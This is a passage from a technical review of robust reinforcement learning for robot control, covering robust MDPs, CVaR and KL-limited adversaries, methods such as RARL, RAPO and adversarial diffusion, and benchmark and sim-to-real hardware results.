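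Researchers call this problem a robust Markov decision process, or robust MDP. An ordinary MDP has states, actions, rewards and a single transition distribution $p(s'\mid s,a)$, while a robust MDP replaces that distribution with a set of possible transition models. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, a library of 17 robust learning algorithms, trace the formulation to Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005). If each model in the set corresponds to one simulator setting, the objective is the max-min objective over Ξ.

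### One unknown machine, or a new one at every step

The standard solution methods assume that the uncertainty set is rectangular, which means that the worst transition distribution may be chosen separately for each state and action. The value of a state then satisfies a Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\big[V(s')\big]\Big\}.$$

A program can solve this by applying the right-hand side repeatedly, and the best policy depends only on the current state. Without rectangularity, the problem is NP-hard in general (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*).

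Rectangularity is a harsher assumption than uncertainty about one fixed machine. Suppose that an arm has to lift a block and then slide it across a table, and that friction is either high or low throughout. Lifting earns 10 points with high friction, which helps the grip, and 2 with low friction. These scores are reversed for sliding, so the arm earns 12 points in total at either friction level. But a rectangular adversary can choose low friction for the lift and high friction for the slide, which leaves 4 points. A policy that nudges the block along for a guaranteed 6 points would score higher under this worst case, although it earns 6 points less at either fixed friction level.

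Rectangularity also removes the benefit of learning about the machine during an attempt. A policy with memory can estimate a fixed friction from the lift and adjust the slide, but that estimate is useless for the slide if the adversary can choose friction again at every step. The assumption is more reasonable for disturbances that change within an attempt, such as gusts of wind.

### CVaR as a worst case

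CVaR is also a worst case, over the changes in probability available to the imaginary adversary of Rigter and colleagues. If $w(\tau)$ is the factor by which this adversary multiplies the probability of trajectory τ, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}\big[w(\tau)R(\tau)\big],\qquad 0\le w(\tau)\le\frac{1}{\alpha},\quad \mathbb{E}[w(\tau)]=1 .$$

The adversary minimizes the average return by multiplying the probabilities of the lowest returns by the maximum factor, 1/α, until the probabilities add up to 1, and giving everything above them a factor of zero. Any other choice would leave probability on a higher return that could be moved to a lower one. For the ten equally likely returns used earlier (100, 95, 90, 90, 85, 80, 70, 60, 30 and 10), α = 0.2 allows a factor of 5. The returns of 10 and 30 then have a probability of 0.5 each, and the average is 20. At α = 0.25, the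 factor is 4, so these two returns get a probability of 0.4 each and the return of 60 gets the remaining 0.2. The average is 28, which matches the CVaR from the integral definition.

Chow and colleagues extend this result from whole trajectories to transition models. At each step, the adversary multiplies the transition probabilities by factors $\delta_t$, and the product of these factors along any trajectory must satisfy

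$$\delta_1\,\delta_2\cdots\delta_T\le\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

They prove that the policy's expected return under the worst such changes equals the CVaR of its return. (Their paper uses costs, so its worst case is a maximum.) The adversary has one budget for the whole trajectory, so it cannot make the most harmful change at every step.

This explains why static and dynamic CVaR differed so much for the robot that returns 100 unless two attempts in a row fail, where each attempt has a 30% chance of failing. At α = 0.2, the adversary's budget for the whole trajectory is a factor of 5, so it can raise the probability of two failures from 9% to 45%, which gives a static CVaR of 55. Dynamic CVaR renews the budget at each attempt. Making a failure certain takes a factor of only 3.3, so the adversary can make both attempts fail, which gives a dynamic CVaR of 0. Chow and colleagues credit Osogami with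 showing that risk measures applied at every step are equivalent to a robust MDP with a rectangular set. They call this approach very conservative.

A trajectory budget can occasionally be harsher than a per-step limit. If the adversary halves the probability of one transition, it can make a later transition ten times as likely and still keep the product of the two changes within a budget of 5. A limit of 5 at every step would not allow the tenfold increase.

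Despite the equivalence, the policy is not robust to every modelling error, because the adversary can only multiply probabilities. An outcome that never occurs in the simulator still has a probability of zero. For example, if torso mass is fixed at 6 in training, no choice of α accounts for a robot with a torso mass of 8.

Even within the training range, a moderate α may not protect against poor performance on the actual robot, which has only one setting. To put all the probability on one of ten equally likely settings, the adversary must multiply that setting's probability by 10. Four parameters, each divided into ten equally likely ranges, give 10,000 combinations, and the adversary can put all the probability on the worst one only if α is 0.0001 or less. At α = 0.1, CVaR over settings averages over the worst thousand combinations, so the policy can still fail badly on a few of them.

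### Exponential weights

CVaR gives every outcome above the threshold a weight of zero because the only limit is on the size of the factors. A limit on the KL divergence between the original and the changed probabilities gives smoother weights. Suppose that setting $k$ has probability $\rho_k$ and expected return $h_k$, and that the adversary solves

$$\min_{w}\;\sum_k w_k h_k\qquad\text{with}\qquad \sum_k w_k\ln\frac{w_k}{\rho_k}\le\kappa,\quad\sum_k w_k=1 ,$$

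where $w_k$ now stands for the new probability of the setting. With a multiplier λ for the KL limit and μ for the sum, setting the derivative for each $w_k$ to zero gives

$$h_k+\lambda\Big(\ln\frac{w_k}{\rho_k}+1\Big)+\mu=0 .$$

The logarithm of $w_k/\rho_k$ is therefore a linear function of the return. Writing β for 1/λ,

$$w_k=\frac{1}{Z}\,\rho_k\,e^{-\beta h_k},$$

where the constant $Z$ makes the weights add up to 1. These are exponential weights, also known as Boltzmann weights. Here β measures pessimism and has nothing to do with the quantile levels of the earlier sections. At β = 0 the weights equal the original probabilities, and as β grows they concentrate on the worst setting. The KL divergence rises steadily along the way, so a program can find the β that matches a given κ by repeatedly halving an interval.

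If three equally likely settings have returns of 100, 60 and 20, and β = 0.02, the exponentials are $e^{-2}$, $e^{-1.2}$ and $e^{-0.4}$, or 0.135, 0.301 and 0.670. Dividing each by their sum of 1.107 gives weights of 0.12, 0.27 and 0.61. The weighted mean return is about 41, compared with an unweighted mean of 60.

| Return in the setting | Domain randomization | CVaR, α = 2/3 | Exponential, β = 0.02 | Max-min |
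|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 1 |
| Weighted value | 60 | 40 | 41 | 20 |

CVaR at α = 2/3 is about as pessimistic as the exponential weights, but it gives no weight to the setting with a return of 100. The exponential weights keep that setting in the update at about a third of its original weight, and their KL divergence from the original weights is 0.18. Once κ reaches ln 3, about 1.1, the adversary can put all the weight on the worst of the three settings, which gives the max-min objective.

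The right β depends on the scale of the rewards. If all returns were ten times larger, β would have to be 0.002 to give the same weights. The KL limit does not depend on this scale, so it is easier to choose in advance.

The same weights can apply to trajectories. For a fixed β, the objective is

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta R(\tau)}\big],$$

which equals the weighted average plus the KL divergence divided by β. Its policy gradient, with a suitable constant baseline, gives each trajectory a weight of

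$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(1-\frac{e^{-\beta R(\tau)}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{-\beta R}]}\right).$$

A good trajectory has a positive weight, but the weight never exceeds 1/β, so exceptional returns get little extra weight. The effect is similar to capping returns gradually instead of sharply.

This objective avoids the flat tail that stopped CVaR training in the puck example, where 75% of attempts returned 20 and the rest 60. At β = 0.02, each gentle push gets a weight of about +24 and each attempt without a push gets −8, so the robot learns to push. The objective also ranks a gentle push (value 60) above a fast one (value about 44).

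Exponential weights are less helpful against noise. For the ten returns at β = 0.02, they give a weighted value of 51 and an effective sample size of 6.6 trajectories. CVaR at α = 0.5 is almost equally pessimistic, with a value of 50, and keeps five trajectories. At higher β, a few bad trajectories also get most of the exponential weight, so the program again learns from very little data.

If no probability rises by more than a factor of 1/α, the KL divergence is at most ln(1/α), which is 1.61 at α = 0.2. An adversary with a KL limit of ln(1/α) can therefore choose any distribution that the CVaR adversary can, so its worst case is at least as low as CVaR.

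### A second learner as the adversary

A second learning program can search for the worst disturbance in a robot simulator, which nobody can write down directly. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL; Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) treats modelling errors as extra forces. Unexpectedly high friction, for example, resembles a force at the contact point that opposes the motion. RARL therefore trains an adversary that pushes the simulated robot at chosen points and receives the negative of the robot's reward.

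Training improves the robot's policy for some iterations while the adversary's policy stays fixed, then improves the adversary's policy while the robot's stays fixed, and repeats the cycle. If the adversary never changed, the robot could learn to resist only that adversary. On the hopper, the adversary applies a two-dimensional force to the foot. It learned to push horizontally against the motion while the hopper was in the air, and to counteract gravity and reduce friction while the foot was on the ground.

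Pinto and colleagues present the method as a way to optimise CVaR without collecting and discarding trajectories, because the adversary steers the robot into the bad ones. The adversary's maximum force replaces the risk level α, and a larger force corresponds to a smaller α, but no formula connects the two. The adversary can also push at full strength at every step, so it resembles a rectangular uncertainty set more than the single budget for the whole trajectory that underlies CVaR.

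"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" (Pinto et al., 2017) trained 50 policies per task with an adversary, each from a different random starting point, and compared them with policies trained by TRPO without one. On the half-cheetah, swimmer, hopper and two-legged walker, the adversarially trained policies had a higher average return and varied less between runs, even when nothing disturbed the robot. They also performed better when mass and friction changed. But the baseline policies had trained on a single physics setting, so the comparison does not show whether an adversary works better than domain randomization.

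The main weakness of adversarial training is instability. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces bias the sampled trajectories and make learning unstable. They also warn that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the robot from completing its task. The robot then gets no successful trajectories to learn from, much as in CVaR training with a very small α. Even a moderate adversary makes learning harder, because each learner's task keeps changing as the other improves.

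Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Adversarial Training Towards Policies with Improved Robustness*, identify two errors in adversarial training. The worst case is hard to find, so the trained adversary may be too weak and the policy may seem more robust than it is. The set of allowed adversaries may also include implausible ones, which makes the policy too pessimistic. They observe that the two errors do not cancel out. A policy can give up performance to resist an impossible push and still be vulnerable to a realistic one that the adversary never found.

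*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) describes how ordinary training reaches high returns with fragile policies, while adversarial training gets trapped at robust policies with low returns. It proposes changing the objective so that training can continue from those robust policies to better ones.

### RAPO

Robust adversarial policy optimization (RAPO), a 2026 method, replaces the free choice of forces with KL limits. It uses exponential weights both for choosing among simulators and for choosing among the possible outcomes of each step. The program keeps an ensemble of simulators with different dynamics parameters and repeats four steps:

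1. Run the policy in the nominal simulator and record the states, actions and rewards.
2. For each recorded state and action, simulate one step in the ensemble and draw $m$ possible next states according to the current ensemble weights. A critic estimates the value $V$ of each.
3. Combine the $m$ values into a pessimistic estimate and use it to update the policy and the critic with PPO.
4. Recompute the ensemble weights so that simulators with low-valued next states count more.

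The pessimistic estimate in the third step is a soft minimum:

$$v_{\text{rob}}=-\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{-\eta V(s'_j)}\Big).$$

The dual temperature η comes from the multiplier on a KL limit ε, just as β did, and a larger η makes the estimate more pessimistic. An ordinary minimum over the $m$ values does not account for the limit, because it always puts all the weight on one sampled state. With 16 sampled states, that gives a KL divergence of ln 16, about 2.8, so any ε below that rules out this weighting.

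The correct η depends on the state and action because the values of the next states are more spread out in some places than in others. Finding it exactly would require a separate numerical search each time, so RAPO instead trains an adversarial network, AdvNet, to predict it from the state and action. AdvNet is trained to make the value estimates as low as possible, with a penalty when the KL divergence exceeds ε. Small errors in η have little effect because the loss in the optimised value grows only with the square of the error. Sampling introduces another error, because a sample of 16 next states will usually miss a rare bad one, so the soft minimum tends to be too optimistic.

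For the ensemble, the program averages the critic's values over the next states from each simulator. These averages replace $h_k$ in the exponential weights, with a separate KL limit κ. An unusually heavy robot may look almost normal after a single step, so the averages can differ very little between simulators. The program still raises β until the divergence reaches κ, which also magnifies the critic's errors. RAPO uses moving averages of the scores to reduce this problem.

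The two limits have a common basis. The KL divergence of a joint distribution over simulators and trajectories splits into a sum:

$$D_{\text{joint}}=D(\text{simulators})+\mathbb{E}\big[D(\text{trajectories within a simulator})\big].$$

The adversary's budget is therefore the sum of a part for the physics and a part for luck, whereas the CVaR budget of 1/α is the product of a factor for each. With one shared KL limit, the worst case would use the same temperature for both. RAPO sets κ and ε separately, so the engineer decides how to divide the pessimism between physics and luck.

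In practice, the limit ε applies anew at every state and action, so this part of RAPO is rectangular. Over a whole trajectory, the discounted divergence can reach ε/(1 − γ), or 100 times ε at γ = 0.99. The theory includes an upper limit on how far the worst-case value can fall below the nominal value. For rewards between 0 and 1, it is

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{2\varepsilon}.$$

The loss scales with the square root of ε, but the limit has little practical use. At γ = 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100 points, and the formula gives a limit below 100 only when ε is below about 0.00005.

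### RAPO's results

The main tests used Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and varied its mass, inertia, friction and motor torque one at a time from 0.5 to 1.5 times their nominal values, with five training runs per method. Within the training range of 0.8 to 1.2 times nominal, RAPO performed about as well as ordinary PPO. Outside that range, PPO's return collapsed, domain randomization only slowed the decline, RARL was unstable and EPOpt was conservative. RAPO's return fell only modestly and stayed high. RAPO also did best outside the training range on the ant, half-cheetah and hopper.

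The sweeps changed one parameter at a time, so they do not show what happens when a robot is both heavier and more slippery than expected. The friction test was also easier than it looks, because factors above 1 did not change the actual friction force.

Removing either AdvNet or the ensemble weights made the policy less robust on Walker2d, and removing both led to the steepest decline outside the training range. The version without AdvNet searched for η numerically but did worse, which is surprising because the search should find the value that the network only approximates. The RAPO paper attributes this to stopping the search after a limited number of iterations. But the full method also corrects each prediction with a numerical search, so the ablation does not isolate the network's contribution.

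In a harder test, a simulated quadrotor had to move a payload hanging from a cable along a looping path. In training, the payload weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long. The out-of-range test used a 0.5 kg payload, almost twice the weight of the quadrotor, on a 1 m cable, with random forces and torques from ranges twice as large.

| Method | Error in range | Error out of range | Crashes out of range |
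|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| Domain randomization | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

RAPO's out-of-range error was about a third lower than EPOpt's or domain randomization's, with almost no loss of accuracy within the training range. The errors cover only successful episodes, which probably favours the methods that crashed, because their hardest episodes are left out. EPOpt's cautious objective brought little benefit over domain randomization here. Its out-of-range error was 0.7 cm lower, but it crashed slightly more often and was less accurate within the training range.

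Crash rates of 12% and 16% are impossible with the stated 20 episodes, since each crash would add 5 percentage points. All of the rates would fit 100 episodes, for example 20 in each of five runs, but the paper does not describe such a design and elsewhere mentions averages over ten trials. The number of episodes matters for the comparison with domain randomization, because zero crashes against two or three in 20 episodes could easily be chance, while zero against 12 in 100 would be strong evidence. RAPO's advantage over PPO is convincing even with 20 episodes, since PPO's 40% rate would mean eight crashes.

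The methods had equal numbers of recorded trajectories and networks of the same size, but RAPO also simulated extra steps in the ensemble, roughly 16 for each recorded step when the ensemble had 16 simulators. EPOpt and domain randomization might have improved with the same amount of extra simulation. Run times were still modest, and every run in a test of different ensemble sizes finished within 45 minutes. In that test, performance on the hopper, half-cheetah and ant stopped improving at about 16 simulators, while performance on Walker2d still improved slightly at 32.

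### Generating bad trajectories with a learned model

RAPO needs simulators whose parameters the engineer can vary, whereas adversarial diffusion works with data from a single environment. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025), in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, train a model to generate trajectories and then steer it towards those with low returns. The policy learns from these trajectories, and occasional runs in the original environment keep the model up to date.

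A diffusion model starts from random noise and turns it into a realistic trajectory in $n$ small steps. At step $i$, it draws the next, less noisy version from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and covariance $\Sigma_i$. A second network predicts the return of the unfinished trajectory, and its gradient $g_i$ points towards higher returns. Adversarial diffusion moves the mean in the opposite direction:

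$$\tau_{i-1}\sim\mathcal{N}\big(\mu_i-c_i\Sigma_i g_i,\;\Sigma_i\big),\qquad c_i=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{n\,g_i^{\top}\Sigma_i g_i}} .$$

The program changes only the states in this way and generates matching actions from the current policy. A smaller α produces a larger shift and worse trajectories.

Foffano and colleagues choose $c_i$ to keep the change within the CVaR limit, so that no trajectory becomes more than 1/α times as likely. Their derivation checks this limit only at the centre of each shifted distribution. Farther out, the ratio between the densities of two normal distributions with the same covariance and different means has no upper limit, so some trajectories can exceed 1/α. The formula does limit the KL divergence to at most ln(1/α)/n per step, or ln(1/α) over all $n$ steps. The method is therefore closer to the KL-limited adversary than to CVaR, and may be more pessimistic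 than CVaR at the same α.

The generated trajectories are also only ten steps long, while a hopper episode can last 1,000. The adversary can use its full budget on each trajectory, so it is closer to a rectangular adversary than to one with a single budget for the whole episode.

In the experiments, the policy trained for 1.5 million steps in one fixed simulator. Foffano and colleagues then changed mass, friction, gravity or motor strength. In most tests, adversarial diffusion had a higher return than the alternatives, which included domain randomization, a max-min method and PolyGRAD, the diffusion method it extends. The comparison with PolyGRAD is the most informative because adversarial diffusion differs from it mainly by steering towards low returns. On the hopper, PolyGRAD had a slightly higher return with unchanged physics (3,347 against 3,280), but its return fell more when the physics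 changed.

The comparison with domain randomization is weaker evidence. On the hopper with unchanged physics, domain randomization reached a return of 2,316, with a standard error of 482 over five runs. Its friction range of 0.1 to 3.0 was much wider than EPOpt's 1.5 to 2.5, and 1.5 million steps may not be enough to learn such a wide range. The max-min method never learned to hop properly and reached a return of 362, although it did reasonably well on some other robots. Doubling the training of the methods without a learned model did not change the overall pattern of results, but the max-min method then did better than adversarial diffusion on the walker with changed physics.

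Adversarial diffusion took 3 days and 20 hours to train on a computing node with an A100 graphics card, while domain randomization took half an hour on a laptop. In the time adversarial diffusion took, the laptop could run about 180 times as many simulated steps of domain randomization. Adversarial diffusion therefore makes little sense where simulation is fast. It is more promising where trajectories are hard to collect, as on a physical robot, but Foffano and colleagues tested it only in simulation.

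The derivation also assumes that rewards and movements change smoothly, which is doubtful when a foot hits the ground. Because the model generates only trajectories that are plausible under the physics it has seen, training does little to prepare the policy for extreme changes in physics. The policy's return fell in some tests of such changes, including the inverted pendulum with a much heavier cart.

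## What tests under changed dynamics and on real machines show

In most comparisons so far, the developers of a new method also chose the tasks and ran the competing methods. Chen and colleagues instead tested many existing methods under the same changes. Their benchmark, released in October 2026, is the broadest evidence on how well robust training works when the dynamics change, but it includes no method that trains on the worst trajectories. Direct evidence that such training beats domain randomization still comes from simulations such as EPOpt's hopper tests, and the hardware trials described below used the average objective.

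### Twenty algorithms under the same changes

The main comparison, by Chen and colleagues, covers 14 robust methods and 6 standard ones. Its 220 test conditions are split evenly between online methods, which learn by running a simulator, and offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of recorded data. Most methods trained on unchanged physics. They then froze each policy and tested it with one change at a time, such as to gravity, body proportions, motor strength or friction, using five training seeds per method and 20 episodes per condition. On the hopper, a score of 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is that of an expert, so one point of score equals about 33 units of return.

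The changes come in four levels of severity, which for the hopper, half-cheetah and two-legged walker are 10, 20, 30 and 40% in either direction. Averaged over all tasks, the robust methods scored 10.3 points more than the standard ones at the mildest level but only 5.1 points more at the strongest. Both groups got worse as the changes grew.

Some of this lead comes from better underlying algorithms, so it is fairer to compare each robust method with the ordinary algorithm it builds on. In that comparison, methods that vary or disturb the simulated environment gained an average of 6.6 points (95% interval 3.8 to 9.6). This average covers only two methods, domain randomization and one version of RARL, which trains an adversary to push the robot.

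In a separate set of hopper tests, Chen and colleagues combined domain randomization with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored experience. Despite the simplicity of domain randomization, the resulting policy led the online methods when motors were weaker, motor strength drifted during the episode, the hopper was suddenly pushed, or commands arrived late. Training had varied only gravity, body proportions and motor strength, by at most 10%, so the policy handled several changes that were absent from training. Its lead was partly due to SAC, because methods that reuse experience generally scored higher than the others on the locomotion tasks.

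ATLA-SA, which trains the policy against an adversary that falsifies its observations, performed best when Chen and colleagues disturbed the observations or the actions. It used about five million training steps, compared with one million for SAC.

These results give tail objectives a strong baseline to beat but do not test them, because the library does not include EPOpt, return capping or quantile gradients. The closest online method it includes is RARL. An obvious next experiment would be to train the randomized SAC policy with a CVaR objective, but the narrow training range would limit what it could show. The worst tenth of settings drawn from a 10% range are still within that range, so a test at 40% would mostly measure how well the policy extrapolates.

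### Several changes at once

A real robot differs from its simulator in many ways at once. To imitate this, Chen and colleagues built two tests that each combined several differences, one for the hopper and one for an arm that pushes an object. They ran only their strongest online method, ATLA-SA with PPO, and their strongest offline method, RORL, which keeps the policy from changing much between similar states. Both fell below half of their nominal scores.

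The hopper result is more worrying because the changes in that test were fairly mild. Link masses ranged from 0.81 to 1.17 times nominal and motor strength from 0.84 to 1.14 times, with action delays of 8 or 16 ms, noisy torques and occasional pushes. Delay alone reduced the score by about two thirds, since a hopper that reacts late falls over. The pushing test was far harsher. It varied link masses from 0.03 to 32 times nominal, and few real arms will differ from their simulators by that much.

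Neither method was trained with varied physics, and the combined tests did not include the randomized SAC policy, so they do not show how well domain randomization would have performed. RAPO's payload test did combine several changes and include domain randomization. RAPO had a smaller error than domain randomization there, but the test covered only one task and was run by RAPO's own developers.

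### A humanoid and a drawer

Chen and colleagues also compared five PPO-based methods on two harder simulated tasks, with three training seeds each. A Unitree G1 humanoid had to walk, and a Franka arm had to open a drawer. Two of the methods maximise reward while limiting a cost, which on the drawer task measures how far the arm violates its joint limits.

One of these methods, RAMU, is sensitive to risk in the model. For each recorded step, it generates several altered next states and gives the worse ones more weight when it estimates future reward and cost. The other, SPiDR, trains with randomized physics and increases the estimated cost wherever simulators with different parameters predict different next states. This makes the policy more cautious where the outcome depends heavily on the unknown physics.

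In drawer tests outside the training range, SPiDR succeeded in 99.6% of episodes and domain randomization did equally well. SPiDR stayed within its cost budget in 84% of episodes, while the randomized policy never did. However, the randomized policy's objective did not include the cost, so its training did not encourage it to protect the joints. The difference shows the value of a cost limit, but it is little evidence of whether a tail objective would beat an average one.

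On the humanoid, the two policies with the highest returns survived only about a quarter of the 20-second episodes when commands arrived 20 to 80 ms late. SPiDR had the best return and the best survival under these delays. It is unclear how much of its lead over domain randomization comes from the cost penalty. The general list of training ranges includes delays of 20 to 60 ms, but the settings given for the randomized humanoid policy include only noisy observations and pushes. If that policy was trained without delays, that could explain its falls.

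RAMU is even harder to judge because it trained without randomized physics. Its natural comparison is ordinary PPO, which also trained on the nominal simulator, but PPO had no cost limit. A test that isolated the effect of RAMU's risk measure would keep the cost limit and the physics the same and change only the weights on the altered next states.

### CVaR as a constraint

An earlier study did test a CVaR method on robots with changed mass. Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, maximised the average return while requiring the worst outcomes to stay above a limit β:

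$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}[R]\qquad\text{with}\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)\ge\beta .$$

Their algorithm, CPPO, turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable strength λ. In the underlying policy gradient, a trajectory with return $R$ gets the weight

$$R-b-\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\max(v-R,0),$$

where $b$ is a baseline and $v$ is a threshold that the program learns along with the policy. Good trajectories keep their ordinary weights, and those below the threshold get an extra penalty. Take the ten returns used throughout, which range from 10 to 100, with α = 0.2, $v=30$, λ = 0.5 and a baseline equal to the mean of 71. The best trajectory then has a weight of +29. The worst has a weight of −111, compared with −61 without the penalty.

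During training, the program resets the limit β for each batch to the average return of the worst trajectories in the previous batch, counting a larger share of the batch than α. The average return of the worst α share therefore has to reach that of a somewhat better group, and β rises as the policy improves.

Ying and colleagues justify the method with a bound on how much performance can change when the transition probabilities change from $p$ to $\hat p$:

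$$|J_p-J_{\hat p}|\le\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,D\,\big(\max_s V(s)-\min_s V(s)\big).$$

$V(s)$ is the policy's expected future return from state $s$ under the original physics. $D$ is the largest total variation distance between the old and new next-state distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound suggests that a policy loses little if its worst states are not much worse than its best ones, so raising the worst returns might help.

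For most robot simulators, though, this bound is too loose to be useful. Their physics is deterministic, so a slightly heavier robot ends up in a slightly different state. The two distributions then do not overlap, and $D$ is 1 however small the change in mass. At γ = 0.99, the bound allows a loss of 198 times the difference between the best and worst states.

Each method was used to train ten policies at standard mass, which were then tested at other masses. CPPO achieved higher returns than ordinary PPO and the other baselines, especially on the hopper and a simulated swimmer. But it also had higher returns than PPO at standard mass (3,145 against 2,726 on the hopper and 183 against 122 on the swimmer), so its lead at other masses may reflect a better policy overall rather than greater robustness. The standard deviation across hopper runs was also much smaller, at 158 compared with 886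 for PPO, so CPPO may have helped mainly by preventing bad training runs.

An older CVaR method's performance fell very little when the mass changed, but only because its policies were poor to begin with. On the hopper, it averaged 1,039 at standard mass.

Ying and colleagues did not compare CPPO with domain randomization. They also did not vary mass during training, so the bad trajectories CPPO learned from came from unlucky starting positions and exploratory actions. The study tests whether caution learned from those trajectories carries over to a change in physics. This is a harder test of CVaR than EPOpt's, because EPOpt varies the physics during training.

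### Pessimism in a planner

Caution about uncertain physics can also make a robot perform worse in the conditions the caution was meant for. *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization for Contact-Rich Sampling-based Predictive Control* (Esteban, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this in Push-T, a simulated task where a round pusher must move a T-shaped block to a target position and angle.

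The program plans instead of training a policy. At each planning step, it draws 128 random action sequences for the next half second and simulates each one in up to 64 models with different friction, masses, contact properties and motor gains. It scores each sequence by its average, highest or lowest cost across the models. It then carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again.

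Over 20 simulated trials per configuration, the optimistic score, which uses the lowest cost, did best or nearly best. The average score came in between, and the pessimistic score generally did worst, often leaving the pusher stalled. Adding models made the pessimistic planner even worse, as expected, because the worst of 64 models is usually more extreme than the worst of 4.

Esteban and colleagues explain the result with two candidate sequences. One has costs of 1, 8 and 9 in three models, and the other has a cost of 4 in all three. A planner using the pessimistic score selects the consistent sequence, but the risky one may be the only one that moves the block. Few random sequences make useful contact, and those that do often succeed in only some of the models. Trying a risky sequence does little harm because the planner can correct a failure at its next step.

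The pessimistic planner shows something close to blindness to success, since it rejects a useful push because the push fails in some models. But it differs from a policy trained for CVaR in two ways. It looks only half a second ahead, and over that time, keeping away from the block may be the best worst-case plan. It also assumes the worst again at every step, as dynamic CVaR does, instead of once for the whole episode.

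The study suggests that pessimism can interact badly with search, but it provides no evidence about trained policies. It covers one task and one simple planning algorithm, and it compares only the extremes and the average, with no CVaR in between. The true physics always came from the same ranges as the planner's models, so the study did not test out-of-range dynamics. Esteban and colleagues call the work extremely preliminary and leave open whether the same tradeoff occurs in policy learning.

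### Average training on real machines

Policies trained for the average return have worked on several real machines, including the puck-pushing arm of Peng and colleagues and the bicycle robot of Jenelten and colleagues. A recent laboratory experiment shows how sensitive such transfer can be to the choice of parameters.

Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, trained one policy to swing up a pendulum hanging from a motorised cart and another to balance it. The balancing policy needed no randomization to work on the real machine. It was trained on a single accurate model and recovered when someone tapped the pendulum up to about 14 degrees from vertical.

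The first swing-up policy, also trained on a single model, broke a plastic wheel in less than two seconds. It had changed the motor voltage from −6.5 to +9.1 volts within 0.02 seconds, and the cart slipped. Xu and Tran then smoothed the commands with a low-pass filter, both in training and in the laboratory, and tried several kinds of randomization, with ranges that started at zero and widened over the first 100 or 500 episodes.

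| Randomized parameters | Range | Simulated successes under the strongest disturbances | Real cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | 82 and 83 of 100, in two versions | failed |
| Three motor parameters | ±5% | 100 of 100 | worked |
| The same three and hinge damping | ±10% | 88 of 100 | failed |
| All physical parameters | ±10% | 88 of 100 | failed |

Only the narrowest randomization worked. The table does not show whether the number of parameters or the width of the ranges caused the other versions to fail, because both changed together and the four-parameter version also widened its ranges more slowly. Xu and Tran describe their tests as limited. Still, a range of 10% is modest for robot learning, so a range that suits one machine can be too wide for another.

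Simulation predicted performance on the real cart poorly. The policies trained without randomization succeeded in all 100 simulated attempts under moderate disturbances, but they never brought the pendulum near upright on the real cart. Even the successful policy typically took 15 to 40 seconds on the real cart, compared with about two seconds in simulation.

Risk-sensitive policies have also been run on real robots. Schneider and colleagues tested one on a four-legged robot in 2024, and SPiDR has been tested on hardware too. Such a trial can isolate the effect of a tail objective only if it also tests a policy trained for average return with the same randomization and amount of simulation.

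Such a test would also need many attempts, because the benefit should appear mainly in rare failures. If one policy fails 10% of the time and the other 5%, an experiment needs more than 400 attempts with each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The 28 attempts with the puck-pushing arm contained only about three failures. Deliberately adding weight, changing the surface or delaying the commands would make failures more common, so fewer attempts would be needed.

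### When the ranges are too wide

The clearest hardware measurement of how much caution reduces performance comes from a test bench that imitates a car's powertrain. In *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026) aimed to suppress the vibration that follows a sudden change in driving force. The bench has backlash, a gap between parts that makes them lose contact and then collide.

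Yonezawa and colleagues randomized two masses, three damping coefficients and the size of the gap, each by up to 50% in either direction. One set of policies learned the whole control task this way, and another learned only a correction to a conventional controller that they had designed from the nominal model. The table gives the tracking error averaged over five trained policies for each learning method. Lower is better.

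| Test | Conventional controller | Randomized policy | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, nominal model | 0.589 | 0.979 | 0.796 |
| Simulation, extreme parameter combinations | 1.670 | 1.478 | 1.091 |
| Real bench, 5 mm gap | 0.263 | 0.400 | 0.234 |
| Real bench, 7.5 mm gap | 0.369 | 0.546 | 0.361 |

The randomized policy beat the conventional controller only when every parameter was at one end of its range. On the nominal model, its error was 66% higher than the controller's. On the real bench, it was about 50% higher, even with the gap at the largest size used in training. The five policies gave almost identical results on the bench, so an unlucky training run cannot explain the difference.

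Yonezawa and colleagues attribute the weak performance partly to excessive randomization, which made the control inputs cautious. The policies also trained for only 500 episodes, and more training might have removed some of the caution. But the bench evidently did not resemble the extreme combinations of settings for which the randomized policy had an advantage. Training on the worst share of settings would have given those combinations even more weight, which would probably have improved the second row of the table but could easily have made the two bench results worse.

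Performance fell much less on the simulated hopper, where training with EPOpt at α = 0.1 reduced average return by only 5%. The difference is plausible because a hopper that stays upright already collects most of its reward, whereas every small error affects performance in vibration control.

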